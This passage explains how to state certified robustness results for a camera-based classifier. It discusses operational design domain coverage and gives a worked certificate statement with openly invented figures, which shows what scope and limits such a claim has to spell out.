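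The existing guidance also requires "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", as quoted in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). The ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The guidance does not specify how to demonstrate this coverage. The paper's method divides each operating condition into ranges, removes combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety, and lists those that have no test data. For a collision-avoidance system, it reduced the number of combinations by roughly 60%.

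This complements a band certificate. For the camera, the conditions might include the sun's height, cloud cover and whether the ground is wet. A certificate covers every small change of light around one test picture, so if the test set has no picture of wet ground at dusk, no certificate applies to those conditions. Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once it contains a single data point, and they acknowledge that coverage does not guarantee correct behaviour.

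### A model certificate statement

The following statement is for the camera in the example, with further invented numbers.

> The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that version 3.1 of the stand classifier gives the correct label for 380 of 500 test pictures (76%) under every change described here. The pictures are 32-by-32 greyscale daylight crops from one fixed camera, taken on 20 days not used for training or for choosing the band. Each change adds a mixture of the nine lowest waves of the two-dimensional DCT (orthonormal scaling, indices 0 to 2 in each direction). The coefficient at (0,0) may change by up to 3.2, those at (0,1) and (1,0) by up to 1.0, and the other six by up to 0.3. All nine may change at once, upwards or downwards. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the encoding network clips any value outside this range before the classifier receives it. Of the other 120 pictures, the classifier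 mislabelled 40 without any change, the verifier found a label-changing input for 50, and it timed out after 300 seconds on 30. The proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and a new picture needs its own proof. The coefficient limits cover the smooth part of 94% of 400 light changes recorded on the same 20 days. The certificates do not cover larger light changes, sharp shadows, sensor noise, blur, camera movement or night-time pictures, nor any of these combined with a permitted change. They also give no protection against an attacker who can use other frequencies.

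Another engineer can use this statement to rebuild the specification and repeat the test on the same network and images. If the statement omitted the scaling, a budget of 3.2 could mean a uniform shift of 0.1 or one far larger than the range from black to white.

The phrase "certified robust" leaves out almost all of this. Readers could think the network withstands any change of up to 8/255 per pixel, or that the guarantee covers untested pictures. "Certified robust to lighting" is still too broad, because lighting changes include hard shadows. If there is room for only one sentence, the operator could write: "For 76% of our test pictures, the label provably stays correct under smooth changes of light within published limits."

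ISO/IEC allows stability comparisons only between networks that perform the same task on the same domain with the same property to prove, so the 76% should not be ranked with pixel-norm results.
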